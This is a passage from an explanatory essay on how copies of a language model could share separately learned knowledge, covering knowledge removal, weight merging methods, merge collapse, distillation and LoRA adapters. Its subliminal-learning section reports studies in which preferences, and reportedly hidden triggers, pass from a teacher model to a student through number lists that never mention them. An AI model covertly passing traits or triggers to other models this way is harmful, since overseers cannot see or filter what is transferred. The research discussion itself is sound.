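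Merullo and colleagues removed the flattest directions from three layers of OLMo-2, a model with seven billion weights. The share of a set of memorised training passages that the model could recite fell from 99.9% to 3.4%, and its score on a separate set of historical quotations fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. The edit also did some general damage, raising perplexity on other text by 20%.

The effect on other tasks varied greatly:

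| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering from a text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts from the weights | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Reasoning hardly suffered, and in some tests it improved. Arithmetic, however, was surprisingly fragile. In one example, the edited model worked through a problem about sheep exactly as before, but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The model may have memorised many sums, or it may do arithmetic with specialised directions that few other tasks use. Either way, the edit could not remove recitation without damaging some arithmetic.

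The edit also affected some kinds of fact more than others. Accuracy on common kinds, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed, but accuracy on a rarer kind, the heads of companies, fell by 78%. The facts in a pump manual are also rare, so the same edit would probably destroy many of them, but it would also destroy rare facts about other subjects. The method can separate narrowly used knowledge from widely used knowledge, but it can't single out knowledge about the pump.

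### From removing knowledge to transplanting it

These experiments contradict the strongest version of the sceptics' argument, that knowledge in a network is too tangled to separate at all. Engineers can suppress most recitation in a finished model and keep its reasoning. If they plan for it before training, they can also confine most of a subject to a small set of weights, with a trade-off that depends on how much other subjects rely on it. Separating out a subject that a finished model learned in the ordinary way is harder, and that is the company's situation with the pump manual.

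Removing knowledge is also easier than transplanting it. An engineer can remove knowledge by breaking a part of the network that it depends on, but that part alone may not be enough to reproduce the knowledge elsewhere. A part taken from copy A may also rely on others that copy B lacks.

The reserved weights in selective gradient masking are the most promising candidate for a part that could be moved to another model. But even these were trained to work with the activations of one network, so they would probably work only in another copy from the same checkpoint, and only if the rest of that copy has changed little. Neither Shilov and colleagues nor Wybitul and colleagues tried installing them in a second model.

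For a direct test, researchers could take two copies of a model that has reserved weights and train only those weights in one copy on new biology text. They would then move the trained weights to the other copy and ask it questions about the new material. This would probably work, because the rest of the model would be the same in both copies. But the reserved weights would be much like an adapter, and engineers would have to set them aside before the learning began. Copy A learned the pump manual without this preparation, so its engineers can readily extract only the whole update.

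## Can models that have learned different things be merged?

The company's engineers have two whole updates, a from the pump manual and b from the tariff schedule. Merging combines such updates after the copies have learned separately. It needs neither document, and the basic arithmetic takes very little computing. But it only makes sense if the weight at each position in the table does the same job in both copies.

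### Why the average of two good networks can be useless

A very small network shows what can go wrong. It takes one number, x, and has two hidden units. Each unit multiplies x by a weight and replaces any negative result with zero. In network 1, the first unit's weight is 1 and the second's is −1. The network then multiplies the first unit's activation by 1 and the second's by −1, and adds the results. If x is 5, the activations are 5 and 0, and the output is 5. If x is −5, the activations are 0 and 5, and the output is −5. So the network always returns x.

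Network 2 is the same, except that its two units have swapped places.

| | Input weights | Output weights | Output for x = 5 | Output for x = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | 5 | −5 |
| Network 2 | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) | 5 | −5 |
| Average | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The two networks behave identically, but their average returns 0 for every input.

Reordering the units in a layer doesn't change what a network computes, as long as each unit keeps its input and output weights. Ten units have 3,628,800 possible orders, and the layers of large language models have thousands of units. Two networks that start from different random weights are unlikely to end up with the same order, so averaging their weights might combine a unit that responds to worn bearings with one that responds to refrigerated cargo.

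In the small example, an engineer can swap network 2's units back before averaging the networks. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) gives methods for finding a matching order in larger networks. After reordering the units, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa could average two separately trained image classifiers with practically no increase in error, if the networks were wide enough. But both classifiers had learned the same task, so this did not test whether averaging can combine different knowledge.

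Copies of one checkpoint usually avoid the problem, because their units start in the same order and fine-tuning seldom changes the weights enough to disturb that order. Researchers can check this by measuring the error at points along a straight line between the two copies' weights. If the error stays low throughout, the networks have linear mode connectivity. Frankle and colleagues found in 2020 that image classifiers trained on the same data in different orders had this property if they had shared an early part of their training.

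The company's copies share all their training except for one document each, so their average will probably be a working language model. But it may lack what only one copy learned.

### Averaging, adding and resolving conflicts

If θ is the checkpoint from which both copies started, the average of their weights is

θ + a/2 + b/2

so the merged model gets only half of each update.

Half an update may not be enough to retain a fact. Suppose that before training, copy A scored the wrong seal 2 points higher than the right one. Training moved the balance by 3 points, so the right seal now leads by 1. If half the update moves the balance half as far, by 1.5 points, the wrong seal leads again by 0.5. But if training had moved the balance by 6 points, half the update would have been enough for the right seal to lead by 1. So averaging may erase facts that a copy has barely learned but keep those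 it has learned thoroughly.

Averaging keeps the full size of any change that the two updates share. If both contain the same change s, their average contains s/2 + s/2 = s.

Engineers can also add the updates and multiply the sum by a chosen number λ, a method that Ilharco and colleagues named task arithmetic:

θ + λ(a + b)

With λ = ½ this is the plain average, and with λ = 1 the model gets both updates in full. *MergeBench* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that engineers choose λ by testing the merged model on sample questions. A larger λ keeps more of what each copy learned but also increases any side effects of the updates.

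A third method, TIES, which Yadav and colleagues published in 2023, tries to resolve conflicts between updates. It first discards small changes. For each weight, it then finds out whether the upward or the downward changes are larger in total, and averages only the changes in that direction. Here is an example with three weights:

| | First weight | Second weight | Third weight |
|---|---|---|---|
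| Update a | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.05 |
| Update b | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Plain average | 0.41 | 0.1 | 0.325 |
| TIES | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

TIES discards 0.02 and 0.05 because they are small, so the large changes to the first and third weights keep their full size. At the second weight, it discards −0.3 because 0.5 is larger. If a fact about the pump depended on that −0.3, the merged model may lose that fact.

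### What only one model knows tends to fade

In *Fuse to Forget*, Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) tested how well averaging preserves knowledge that only one model has. They trained copies of BERT, an older language model, to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. In part of each copy's training text, they inserted special words that gave away the answer through a simple rule, such as which of two words came first. Each copy learned to judge reviews and also learned its own shortcut, which it applied with more than 95% accuracy.

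The researchers then averaged six of these models. The averaged model classified ordinary reviews slightly more accurately than the individual models did, but it did little better than chance when it had to rely on one of the shortcuts. A single model trained on all the data together learned most of the shortcuts, so the network was large enough to hold them. In another test, two models shared one shortcut and each had one of its own. Their average kept the shared shortcut, with a small drop in accuracy, but mostly lost the other two.

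This is what we would expect from the arithmetic. Zaman and colleagues also found that models tended to use similar weights for shared knowledge and different weights for unshared knowledge. The researchers see the loss as useful because averaging could remove one model's biases or the private details it has memorised. For the company, the loss would be a failure because only copy A has learned the contents of the pump manual.

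The loss was less complete in a test of memorisation. The researchers fine-tuned three copies of GPT-2 on news articles, giving some articles to all three copies and others to only one. Their memorisation score is 1.00 for the original model and falls as a model memorises more. Each copy scored 0.22 on its own articles. The model made by averaging the three copies scored about 0.66 on articles that only one copy had seen and 0.24 on the shared ones. So averaging greatly weakened the memorisation of articles that only one copy had seen, but did not remove it entirely.

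Hess, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2025), in *Forgetting of Task-Specific Knowledge in Model Merging-Based Continual Learning*, found the same pattern in image recognition. They started with a network that correctly identified the objects in 61.3% of a set of pictures. They fine-tuned one copy on pictures with a small square whose colour gave away the answer, and another on pictures with a patch of grey noise that gave it away. On pictures with the coloured square, the first copy was right 98.6% of the time and the second 59.4%. The model made by averaging the two copies was right only 65.0% of the time, so it had lost most of the first copy's ability to use the colour. When both copies had learned to use the colour, the averaged model was right 96.7% of the time.

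The loss was smaller when the researchers trained a single copy on the coloured squares, then on the noise patches, and averaged its weights from before and after the second stage. The averaged model was right on 79.7% of the pictures with coloured squares. The company could do something similar by training copy A on the tariffs too, but it would have to repeat copy B's training.

Both studies used small networks and plain averaging. Better methods and larger models might preserve more.

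### Merging works better for skills

He and colleagues tested eight merging methods on newer language models. They used eight base models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma families, with two to nine billion weights. From each, they made five specialists, in mathematics, programming, following instructions, understanding several languages and refusing harmful requests. They then merged the five specialists and compared the result with each specialist in its own field. The table shows what percentage of the specialists' scores the merged model reached on average.

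| Base model | Plain average | Task arithmetic | TIES | Best of all methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 66.4 | 70.3 | 61.7 | 76.9 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 57.0 | 72.9 | 63.0 | 80.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 81.1 | 84.8 | 81.4 | 91.7 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 89.4 | 91.1 | 92.1 | 92.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, instruction-tuned | 88.6 | 90.0 | 93.7 | 95.2 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion, instruction-tuned | 98.3 | 104.6 | 101.1 | 106.5 |

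Merging worked better with the larger models, perhaps because they have more room for several skills. He and colleagues write that methods "consistently recover over 90%" of the specialists' performance on the larger models without instruction tuning. But in their detailed results, only two of the nine methods passed 90% on Llama 3.1, and four did on Gemma 2, counting two versions of one method separately.

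Instruction tuning, an extra stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests, also helped. The researchers suggest it helps because it lengthens the training that the specialists share before they are trained separately.

These percentages overstate how much of the new learning survived, because they include abilities that the base model already had. Suppose the base model scores 60 on a mathematics test, the specialist 80 and the merged model 72. The merged model reaches 90% of the specialist's score but keeps only 60% of its 20-point improvement.

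Still, broad skills seem to survive merging better than the shortcuts did. One likely reason is that the base model already has much of the skill, so specialists only need to strengthen it. A skill can also deteriorate gradually. A model that has lost part of what it learned about programming can still write many programs correctly, but the mechanic can't use a nearly correct answer about which seal to fit.

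Merging doesn't save much computing, since training five specialists takes about as much as training one model on all five subjects. That single model usually did better in the five fields, although merged models retained more of the base model's knowledge of other things. The main advantage of merging is that teams can work separately, each with its own methods and data. He and colleagues say merging is still rare in developing major models. One exception is Command A, a language model that Cohere released in 2025 and built partly by merging separately trained specialists. Meta also averaged versions of Llama 3, but these differed in their training settings, not their subjects.

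### Two copies with different facts

Suppose one model learns fact X and another learns fact Y. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), an unreviewed technical report, comes closest to testing whether both models can then be made to know both facts. Liu and colleagues used a published version of Qwen3, a language model with 1.7 billion weights, whose file stores most weights in 4 bits each. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so many slightly different numbers are rounded to the same one. Liu and colleagues limited how far training could move each weight, so that rounding would undo the change. They stored the changes separately, aiming to teach the model new facts without altering the file its users rely on.

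Engineers can use the same limit to merge copies of a model. Suppose a weight can move by 0.02 in either direction before it rounds to a different value. If two copies may each move it by at most 0.01, the engineers can add the two changes without exceeding the limit. Both changes keep their full size instead of being halved by averaging, although each copy could change the weight less while learning.

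While each copy learned its facts, Liu and colleagues also trained it to keep its predictions on unrelated Wikipedia text close to the original model's, so that its behavior on other subjects would change little. They call an update trained this way "inert".

They divided a collection of 291 real facts by subject, and one copy learned the medical facts while the other learned the rest. The table shows how many facts each copy could recall on average before the merge, and how many of the full set the merged model could recall. The last column gives perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Lower is better, and the original model scored 28.5.

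| Method of merging | Recall before | Recall after | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 94.4% | 20.5% | 40.8 |
| TIES | 94.4% | 25.6% | 35.9 |
| Keep the larger change to each weight | 94.4% | 47.3% | 68.3 |
| Add both updates, then cut back to the limit | 94.4% | 62.3% | 94.6 |
| Give each copy half the room, then add | 92.1% | 67.1% | 106.2 |
| The same, with inert updates | 92.9% | 86.6% | 29.6 |

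With the last method, the merged model recalled 82.7% of one copy's facts and a larger share of the other's. It also kept nearly all of the original model's ability to predict other text.

Only the copies in the last row had inert updates, so the merging rule alone does not explain the difference between 86.6% and 20.5%. Without inert updates, recall was still 67.1% when each copy had half the room, but perplexity rose to almost four times the original's. Most of the improvement in recall over averaging therefore came from adding the updates. Making them inert raised recall further and prevented most of the damage to other abilities.

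Averaging updates even once still reduces recall when the updates are inert. In another experiment on the real facts, Liu and colleagues averaged two inert updates after the first of three rounds of training, and recall fell from 94.5% to 18.1%.

The method worked much less well with more copies. When the researchers divided the real facts among four copies, each with a quarter of the room and an inert update, the merged model recalled 50.7%. Of the two copies with the least training text, 68 and 156 sentences, one kept 24% of its facts and the other 3%, while the two copies with more text kept 56% each. With eight copies, the merged model recalled 2.4%, and at least one copy lost all its facts.

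This is still good evidence that merging two copies can combine their separate facts without text or retraining. But the engineers had to prepare both copies for the merge before either copy learned anything, and the company's copies have already finished their training. The copies also came from one checkpoint, so the result is only weak evidence about machines in general. The researchers tested each copy's facts separately and did not ask questions that needed one fact from each copy, as the company's question about the worn bearing does.

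### Interference between copies that share no changed weights

These losses may occur because both copies changed the same weights. Liu and colleagues tested this by letting one copy change only the even-numbered layers and the other only the odd-numbered ones. The copies therefore changed no weights in common, and the merge could keep every change intact.

The test used invented facts, written in sentences that followed the same template and differed mainly in the names. Before the merge, the two copies recalled 35% and 39% of their own facts. The merged model recalled 23% of the first copy's facts and 15% of the second's. Merging four copies reduced recall from 15–40% to about the level of guessing.

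These losses happened because every input passes through every layer. In the merged model, a question about the first copy's facts also passes through the second copy's layers, which respond to whatever resembles their own training text. The researchers measured this by attaching one copy's update to the original model and recording how much it changed the model's predictions. In the experiment with four copies, an update changed the predictions for the other copies' questions almost as much as for its own (5.1 against 5.7 on their scale). The update was evidently responding to the template more than to the particular names.

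A small change can make the merged model lose a fact. If the first copy's layers give the right answer a lead of 1 point, and the second copy's layers give another answer a lead of 1.5 points, the merged model gets it wrong. The layers also receive different activations from those they received in training, because the layers between them have changed.

Inert updates address this by discouraging a response to other subjects. They worked much better with the real facts than with the invented ones. In the test with real facts, one copy had learned medicine and the other different subjects, and inert updates cut the unwanted effect on the other copy's questions to about a tenth. A pump manual and a tariff schedule probably differ enough to benefit. Two repair manuals for similar pumps would be harder, because questions about one pump would look much like questions about the other.

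Merging several times while the copies are still learning can also correct interference. When Liu and colleagues averaged the two ordinary copies three times during training on the real facts, recall reached 79.7%, compared with 20.5% for a single average at the end. With inert updates, three merges raised recall to 86.2%. Four ordinary copies needed more merges, reaching 39.6% with three and 77.7% with six. Damage from each merge showed up in the copies' errors, so further training could repair it. This is a slower form of pooling, and it doesn't help copies that have already finished learning.

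### When merging breaks the whole model

A failed merge can also leave a model much worse than the base model its specialists came from. In *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) examined 22 merges from four families of models. The results fell into two separate groups, with 7 destructive merges and 15 that left the model about as good as the base model or better.

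In one destructive case, Lee and colleagues merged two specialist models, one for mathematics and one for programming, that developers had made from Qwen2.5, a base model with seven billion weights. The base model averaged 68.0% on six tests, and the specialists averaged 61.5% and 64.8%. They scaled the specialists' updates to the same length and added a quarter of each to the base model, changing only the feed-forward weights. The merged model averaged 49.5%. It solved 22.0% of a set of school mathematics problems, although each specialist had solved more than 80%. When they added half of each update, as in a plain average, the six-test average fell to 28.8%.

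They also looked for a way to predict such failures from the weights alone. For each weight, they calculate how much the updates differ from one another, using the variance. With two updates, this is

variance = ((a − b) / 2)²

so changes of 0.6 and −0.2 to the same weight give 0.16. Averaging this over the weights gives a number I, and the predicted disturbance is

score = c × √(I / K)

where K is the number of specialists and c is the share of their average update that the merge applies. For a model with seven billion weights, this takes about two minutes on an ordinary processor.

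Five of the seven destructive merges scored above a threshold that the researchers set, and none of the harmless ones did. The researchers then fixed the threshold and predicted the results of 14 merges before evaluating them. Most of these merges are among the 22. Twelve predictions were right. The other two merges collapsed despite low scores, so a low score does not guarantee that a merge will work.

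One of these mistakes involved two versions of the same programming model. Their updates were nearly alike, which explains the low score, but both versions' weights were far from the base model's. Applying half of that shared change, and only to the feed-forward weights, probably broke the merged model. Merging can therefore fail even when models share a starting checkpoint, if they have since had a lot of further training.

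Disagreement over whether to raise or lower a weight, which TIES tries to resolve, was a misleading warning sign, because the destructive merges tended to have less of it than the harmless ones. With TIES, the mathematics and programming merge still collapsed, to an average of 61.1%, though the damage was smaller. The size of the updates seems to matter more than how often their directions conflict.

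Lee and colleagues tested this by training two smaller specialists themselves, one on Japanese web pages and the other on biomedical abstracts. After each had trained on a billion tokens, merging them did no harm. The researchers then continued training for up to another billion tokens with steps five times as large. Both specialists improved in their own fields, but the merged model scored only 35.8%, compared with 56.1% for the base model.

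Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) offer a theoretical explanation in *A Unified Generalization Framework for Model Merging*. Longer fine-tuning reduces a specialist's error on its training data but makes its weights depend more on the particular examples it saw. In their analysis, this dependence grows with the number of training steps and with the square of the step size. A merged model should therefore improve with longer fine-tuning at first and then get worse. They report that thousands of fine-tuned image classifiers followed the predicted trends, though this is not direct evidence about language models.

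Lee and colleagues also propose a repair called PRISM, which averages the updates and then removes or shrinks the changes that are small compared with the disagreement between specialists. For the mathematics and programming merge, PRISM brought the average score on the six tests back to 67.8%. But it left only about 0.1% of the affected weights changed, and the total change was 2.2% as large as with plain averaging. Shrinking the whole averaged update to that size did just as well, scoring 68.1% on average, although PRISM did better at programming.

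The repair therefore protects the base model more than it combines the specialists. On a harder set of mathematics problems, the mathematics specialist solved 53.6% and the repaired merged model solved 30.2%. On one programming test, the programming specialist scored 59.8% and the merged model scored 51.2%.

The company's merged model is unlikely to collapse, because learning a single manual takes little training compared with what these specialists received. The researchers also screened 28 pairs of public models without a programming specialist, and every pair scored below half the threshold. The company's model would more likely keep working as a language model but lose much of what it learned from the manual and the tariffs.

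### Models with different origins or designs

All the language models in these merging experiments started from a common base model, and Li and colleagues' theory assumes one too. But merging can fail even when models share a base. In an earlier test mentioned by He and colleagues, merging CodeLlama, a programming model, with the chat version of Llama 2 caused serious damage, although Meta had developed both from Llama 2. Specialists can also become incompatible if developers change how the models split text into tokens or represent the position of each word.

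Language models that learned separately from different random weights are harder to merge. If they have the same layout, engineers can try to reorder the units of one to match the other, but reordering can only pair up units that exist in both. If one network detects worn bearings with a single unit and the other uses fifty units together, reordering can't match them. In experiments by Michaud and colleagues, small networks of the same kind separated two skills to different degrees, depending partly on their random starting weights, which suggests that such differences are common. The success of *Git Re-Basin* with image classifiers is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether two language models can be reordered and merged without losing the different facts they learned.

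If two models have different layouts, an engineer cannot directly average their weights. She would first have to convert one model's weights into a form that fits the other, which requires knowing which parts of the two networks do the same job. Yudkowsky had something close to this in mind when he argued that AIs with different designs would need a great deal of work to exchange what they know. Such models can still learn from each other's outputs.

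## How can models share knowledge without combining their weights?

The company can also pass what copy A learned to copy B without combining their weights. It can train B on A's answers, attach a small file of extra weights to B, give B a written document, or feed A's activations into B. All of these methods except the extra weights can also work, to some degree, between models with different designs.

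### Training one model on another's outputs

Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean popularised it in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), mainly as a way to make large models smaller.

A student can learn more from a teacher's full output than from the right answer alone. Before a language model picks its next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Asked what the pump's seal is made of, copy A might give 70% to "nitrile", 25% to "rubber" and almost nothing to "bronze". A student that trains on these probabilities learns that "rubber" is nearly right, whereas training only on the answer "nitrile" would treat "rubber" and "bronze" as equally wrong, even though nitrile is a kind of rubber.

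Hinton and his co-authors showed how much a student network can learn from a teacher network's probabilities. They trained the student to recognise handwritten digits but removed every 3 from its training pictures. The student could still learn something about 3s because the teacher gave some 2s and 8s a small probability of being a 3. At first the student answered "3" too rarely, but after the researchers corrected this, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

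A common way to measure how far a student is from its teacher at one token is

distance = sum over all tokens of p × log(p / q)

where p is the student's probability for a token and q is the teacher's. If the student gives two seals 50% each and the teacher gives them 90% and 10%, the distance is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 with natural logarithms. It falls to zero when the two agree.

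The engineers also have to decide which model writes the training text. If A writes it, B trains only on continuing A's good answers. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that when B later works alone, an early mistake takes it into situations it never trained on. In on-policy distillation, B (the student) therefore writes the text, and A (the teacher) supplies its probabilities at every token. B learns how A would continue B's own text, including after B's mistakes.

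### Many specialists, one student

AI developers now use this method to combine what separate models have learned. They train several specialists, for example in mathematics and programming, and then distil them all into one student. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on a family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a student with more than ten teachers. Distillation replaced a stage of reinforcement learning on a mixture of subjects. The report says this approach largely avoids the drop in performance that merging weights often causes.

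DeepSeek compares the teacher's and student's probabilities for every token in a vocabulary of more than 100,000. Using only the teacher's probability for the token the student wrote takes fewer resources, but DeepSeek found that it gives noisy gradients and often makes training unstable. *Motif 3* (2026) used this method anyway, with seven specialists. Adding teachers need not add much computing during distillation, because each of the student's attempts can go to a single teacher. Solar Open 2's developers had twelve specialists with 250 billion weights each. They kept one at a time on the graphics processors and swapped in the others as needed.

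*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the electronics company Xiaomi, gives scores from before and after such a stage:

| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| Repairing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Searching the web (BrowseComp) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
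| Creative writing (Arena-Hard) | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

The student slightly overtook its teachers in mathematics and programming. In web search, it closed only about a third of the gap with its teacher. Its creative writing got worse, even though its teacher there was a copy of itself from before this stage.

### What distillation costs

In reinforcement learning, a model typically gets one score for a whole attempt. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) gives developers' usual argument for distillation, that a teacher can give feedback on every token. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation on a model with eight billion weights. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU hours and raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 55.0% to 67.6%. On-policy distillation took 1,800 GPU hours and raised it to 74.4%. Thinking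 Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* reports a similar saving in a replication.

Developers have since found ways to reduce the computing further. Xiaomi claims that its students match their teachers' best performance with less than a fiftieth of the computing that the usual fine-tuning and reinforcement learning would take. In one experiment in *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026), having the student write all its answers once, before training, cut 100 training steps from 56.8 GPU hours to about 5. If the specialists share a base model, developers may not need to train the student at all. After the teachers process a few hundred of their own answers, *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) calculates each layer of the combined model directly, which makes the method closer to merging.

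Training a model originally takes far more computation. Qwen3's developers trained their models on about 36 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token, so a model with 8.2 billion weights needs about 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations. At 400 trillion operations a second, that is about 1.2 million GPU hours. Distillation's 1,800 hours would be about 0.15% of that total.

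The student had already been through the original training and earlier distillation, so it mostly had to improve abilities it already had. The 0.15% figure therefore doesn't show that a student can learn everything a teacher knows with so little training, and it also excludes the teacher's own training. The saving would probably be much smaller for the pump manual, because B has never seen the manual's facts and will need many examples of each one, whether they come from A or from a paraphrased manual.

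### What the student doesn't learn

A student model can score well on the kinds of problems it trained on and still do worse on others. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) first tested this in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, using a tiny language model and arithmetic problems of graded difficulty. The teacher trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations and also improved on problems with 15 to 17. The student gained 93–96% of the teacher's improvement on problems in the training range but only 76–86% on the harder ones.

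The researchers then distilled Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, into one with eight billion, using separate sets of mathematics problems. On tests similar to the training problems, the student reached 99.3% of the teacher's score. On harder competitions, it did 3.7% worse than before distillation, even though the teacher generally did better on them than the original student. The training problems did not bring out the teacher's stronger knowledge.

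The researchers also trained students on two separate abilities and tested them on tasks that needed both. One student learned programming from one teacher and how to handle long documents from another. It improved on all the tests of each ability alone, but on programming tasks with long documents it stayed at about its original level, below both teachers. Across three such combinations, the students scored 18–24% below the best teachers. The company's question about the worn bearing also requires combining things learned separately.

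Combining broader training data with a stronger teacher removed the losses on unfamiliar problems in their experiments. More data of the same kind may not be enough. In *USA*, a study named after its training method, Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) increased the mathematics training set from 1,000 examples to 7,000, but the student still stopped improving well below its teacher's performance.

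Distillation is therefore complete only for the knowledge that the training examples draw out of A. It can be additive if the examples also cover what B should keep, but any training that changes B's weights can damage what B knows about tariffs. Engineers can try to make distillation selective by asking A only about pumps, but A's answers may also pass on information that the engineers can't see in them.

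### Learning to love owls from numbers

Cloud and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a model can pick up another model's preference from training data that never mentions it. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed any output that contained anything but numbers, then trained a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named owls much more often than it had before training.

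Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated this with a Qwen model and other animals in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They trained the student on 10,000 number lists from a teacher with a preference for wolves. When the model's standard instructions, which call it Qwen, came before both the training examples and the questions, training raised the share of the student's answers about favourites that mentioned wolves from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%. When the instructions called it ChatGPT instead, the share reached 97.9%.

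The memory with two weights shows how this can happen. The teacher and student both start with the weights (3, 4), so the bolts cue (1, 0) gives 3 and the oil cue (0.6, 0.8) gives 5. The teacher then learns that the cover has 4 bolts, which changes its weights to (4, 4) and also raises its answer about the oil to 5.6.

Now the student trains only on the teacher's answer about the oil. The smallest change to the student's weights that raises its answer to 5.6 is (0.36, 0.48), which makes the weights (3.36, 4.48). Its answer about the bolts also rises, from 3 to 3.36, closer to the teacher's 4, although no training example mentioned bolts.

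This depends on the student and teacher starting with the same weights. Another student might start with the weights (8, 0.25), which also give 5 for the oil but 8 for the bolts. The same training raises its answer about the bolts to 8.36, further from the teacher's. Cloud and colleagues proved a general version for students that start with the teacher's original weights. Under certain conditions, a small enough training step toward the teacher's outputs never moves the student's weights away from the teacher's, whatever the inputs.

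In language models, the teacher seems to pass something quite simple to the student. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), Blank, Bhatia and colleagues found that telling a model it loves an animal mostly shifts its activations in one direction. Students trained on the teacher's numbers learned a closely aligned shift. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the preference barely transferred. For some animals, such as giraffes and frogs, adding the shift to a model's activations did not produce the preference, and the preference did not transfer through numbers either.

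According to the original study's abstract, quoted in Schneier's *Subliminal Learning in AIs* (2025), the effect occurs only when teacher and student have the same base model. Tang, Anand and Paulo have since found exceptions, reported in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026). They trained many small students with various settings and counted those with a stronger preference for the animal than any control student had.

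| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

So a common origin isn't necessary, but the effect is much weaker without it. Tang and colleagues also found that number frequencies alone can carry part of the signal. Made-up lists that matched the teacher's only in how often each number appeared passed on 40–92% of the preference in one family of models and 5–36% in another.

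The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it mostly disappeared when they asked the question without the standard instructions that had preceded every training example. It also disappeared when they trained all the student's weights instead of an adapter, although Tang and colleagues did produce the effect in a small model by training all its weights.

These experiments mostly concern preferences, and they don't suggest that copy B would learn the service staff's telephone numbers from lists of numbers. But according to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), which reviews the earlier work, some abilities and hidden triggers can pass this way too. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often pick up related traits as well as the teacher's own. The effect is strongest between models that come from the same checkpoint, as the company's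 copies do. Engineers therefore can't be sure that B will learn only about pumps, even if they remove every unwanted word from A's answers.

### Attaching a small file of weights

An adapter avoids most of these problems because it leaves the original weights alone. The most common type, LoRA, keeps each of the model's tables of weights, W₀, fixed and adds the product of two much smaller tables:

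W = W₀ + s × P × Q

Here s is a number that sets the strength of the change. Training changes only P and Q, which can be much smaller than W₀. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. P could have 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and Q 8 rows and 4,096 columns, for a total of 65,536 weights, or about 0.4% as many.

If the company had trained copy A this way, everything A learned from the manual would be in one small file. Engineers could attach this file to copy B to answer questions about the pump and detach it afterwards. The file would have enough room, because a manual of 150,000 tokens contains about 2.7 million bits at 18 bits per token, and an adapter with 10 million weights can memorise about 20 million bits at the measured rate of 2 bits per weight.

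Laurent Itti, Yunhao Ge and colleagues at the University of Southern California tested a similar arrangement with 102 agents in *Lightweight Learner for Shared Knowledge Lifelong Learning* (2023). Each agent learned one image-recognition task, such as identifying car models, flowers or diseases on chest X-rays. All the agents had the same fixed network, which held most of the weights, and each trained a small module for its own task. The agents then sent one another their modules, along with a summary of how the fixed network represented typical pictures for each task. An agent could use these summaries to choose the right module for a new picture.

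In the end, every agent could do all 102 tasks. USC Viterbi, the university's engineering school, reports that this was 101.5 times as fast as having one agent learn all the tasks, including the time for sharing. Having 102 agents learn at once saved time but didn't reduce the total work. The tasks were also limited to recognising what was in a picture, and each picture needed only one module.

Under those conditions, a module passes all four tests of a clean transfer. The receiver gets exactly what the sender's module learned, the transfer overwrites nothing in the receiver, and sending the small file takes few resources. The transfer is also selective because none of the sender's other modules come along, although the module itself may still contain habits or telephone numbers from its training data. The conditions are strict, however, because both agents need the same fixed network and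 the engineers must put the learning into a module from the start.

### When one question needs two adapters

The worn-bearing question needs both the pump adapter and the port adapter. Attaching both at once gives

W = W₀ + s × P₁ × Q₁ + s × P₂ × Q₂

which is the sum of two updates again, so the two can interfere just as they do in merging. Neither adapter has trained with the other one present.

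Whether this works depends on the subjects. Zhong and colleagues distilled separate specialists in mathematics, science and programming, then combined their updates in pairs. They trained all the weights rather than adapters, but the addition is the same. Combining programming with mathematics improved results in both subjects, but combining mathematics with science made both worse than training on one subject, whichever of the four merging methods they used. In the pair that failed, more of the weights had changed by similar amounts in both specialists.

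They addressed this by training each specialist so that small disturbances to the weights that had changed most would do little harm. This turned the losses into gains, and the merged models scored on average more than four points higher than models trained on a single subject. But engineers again have to prepare the models before merging them.

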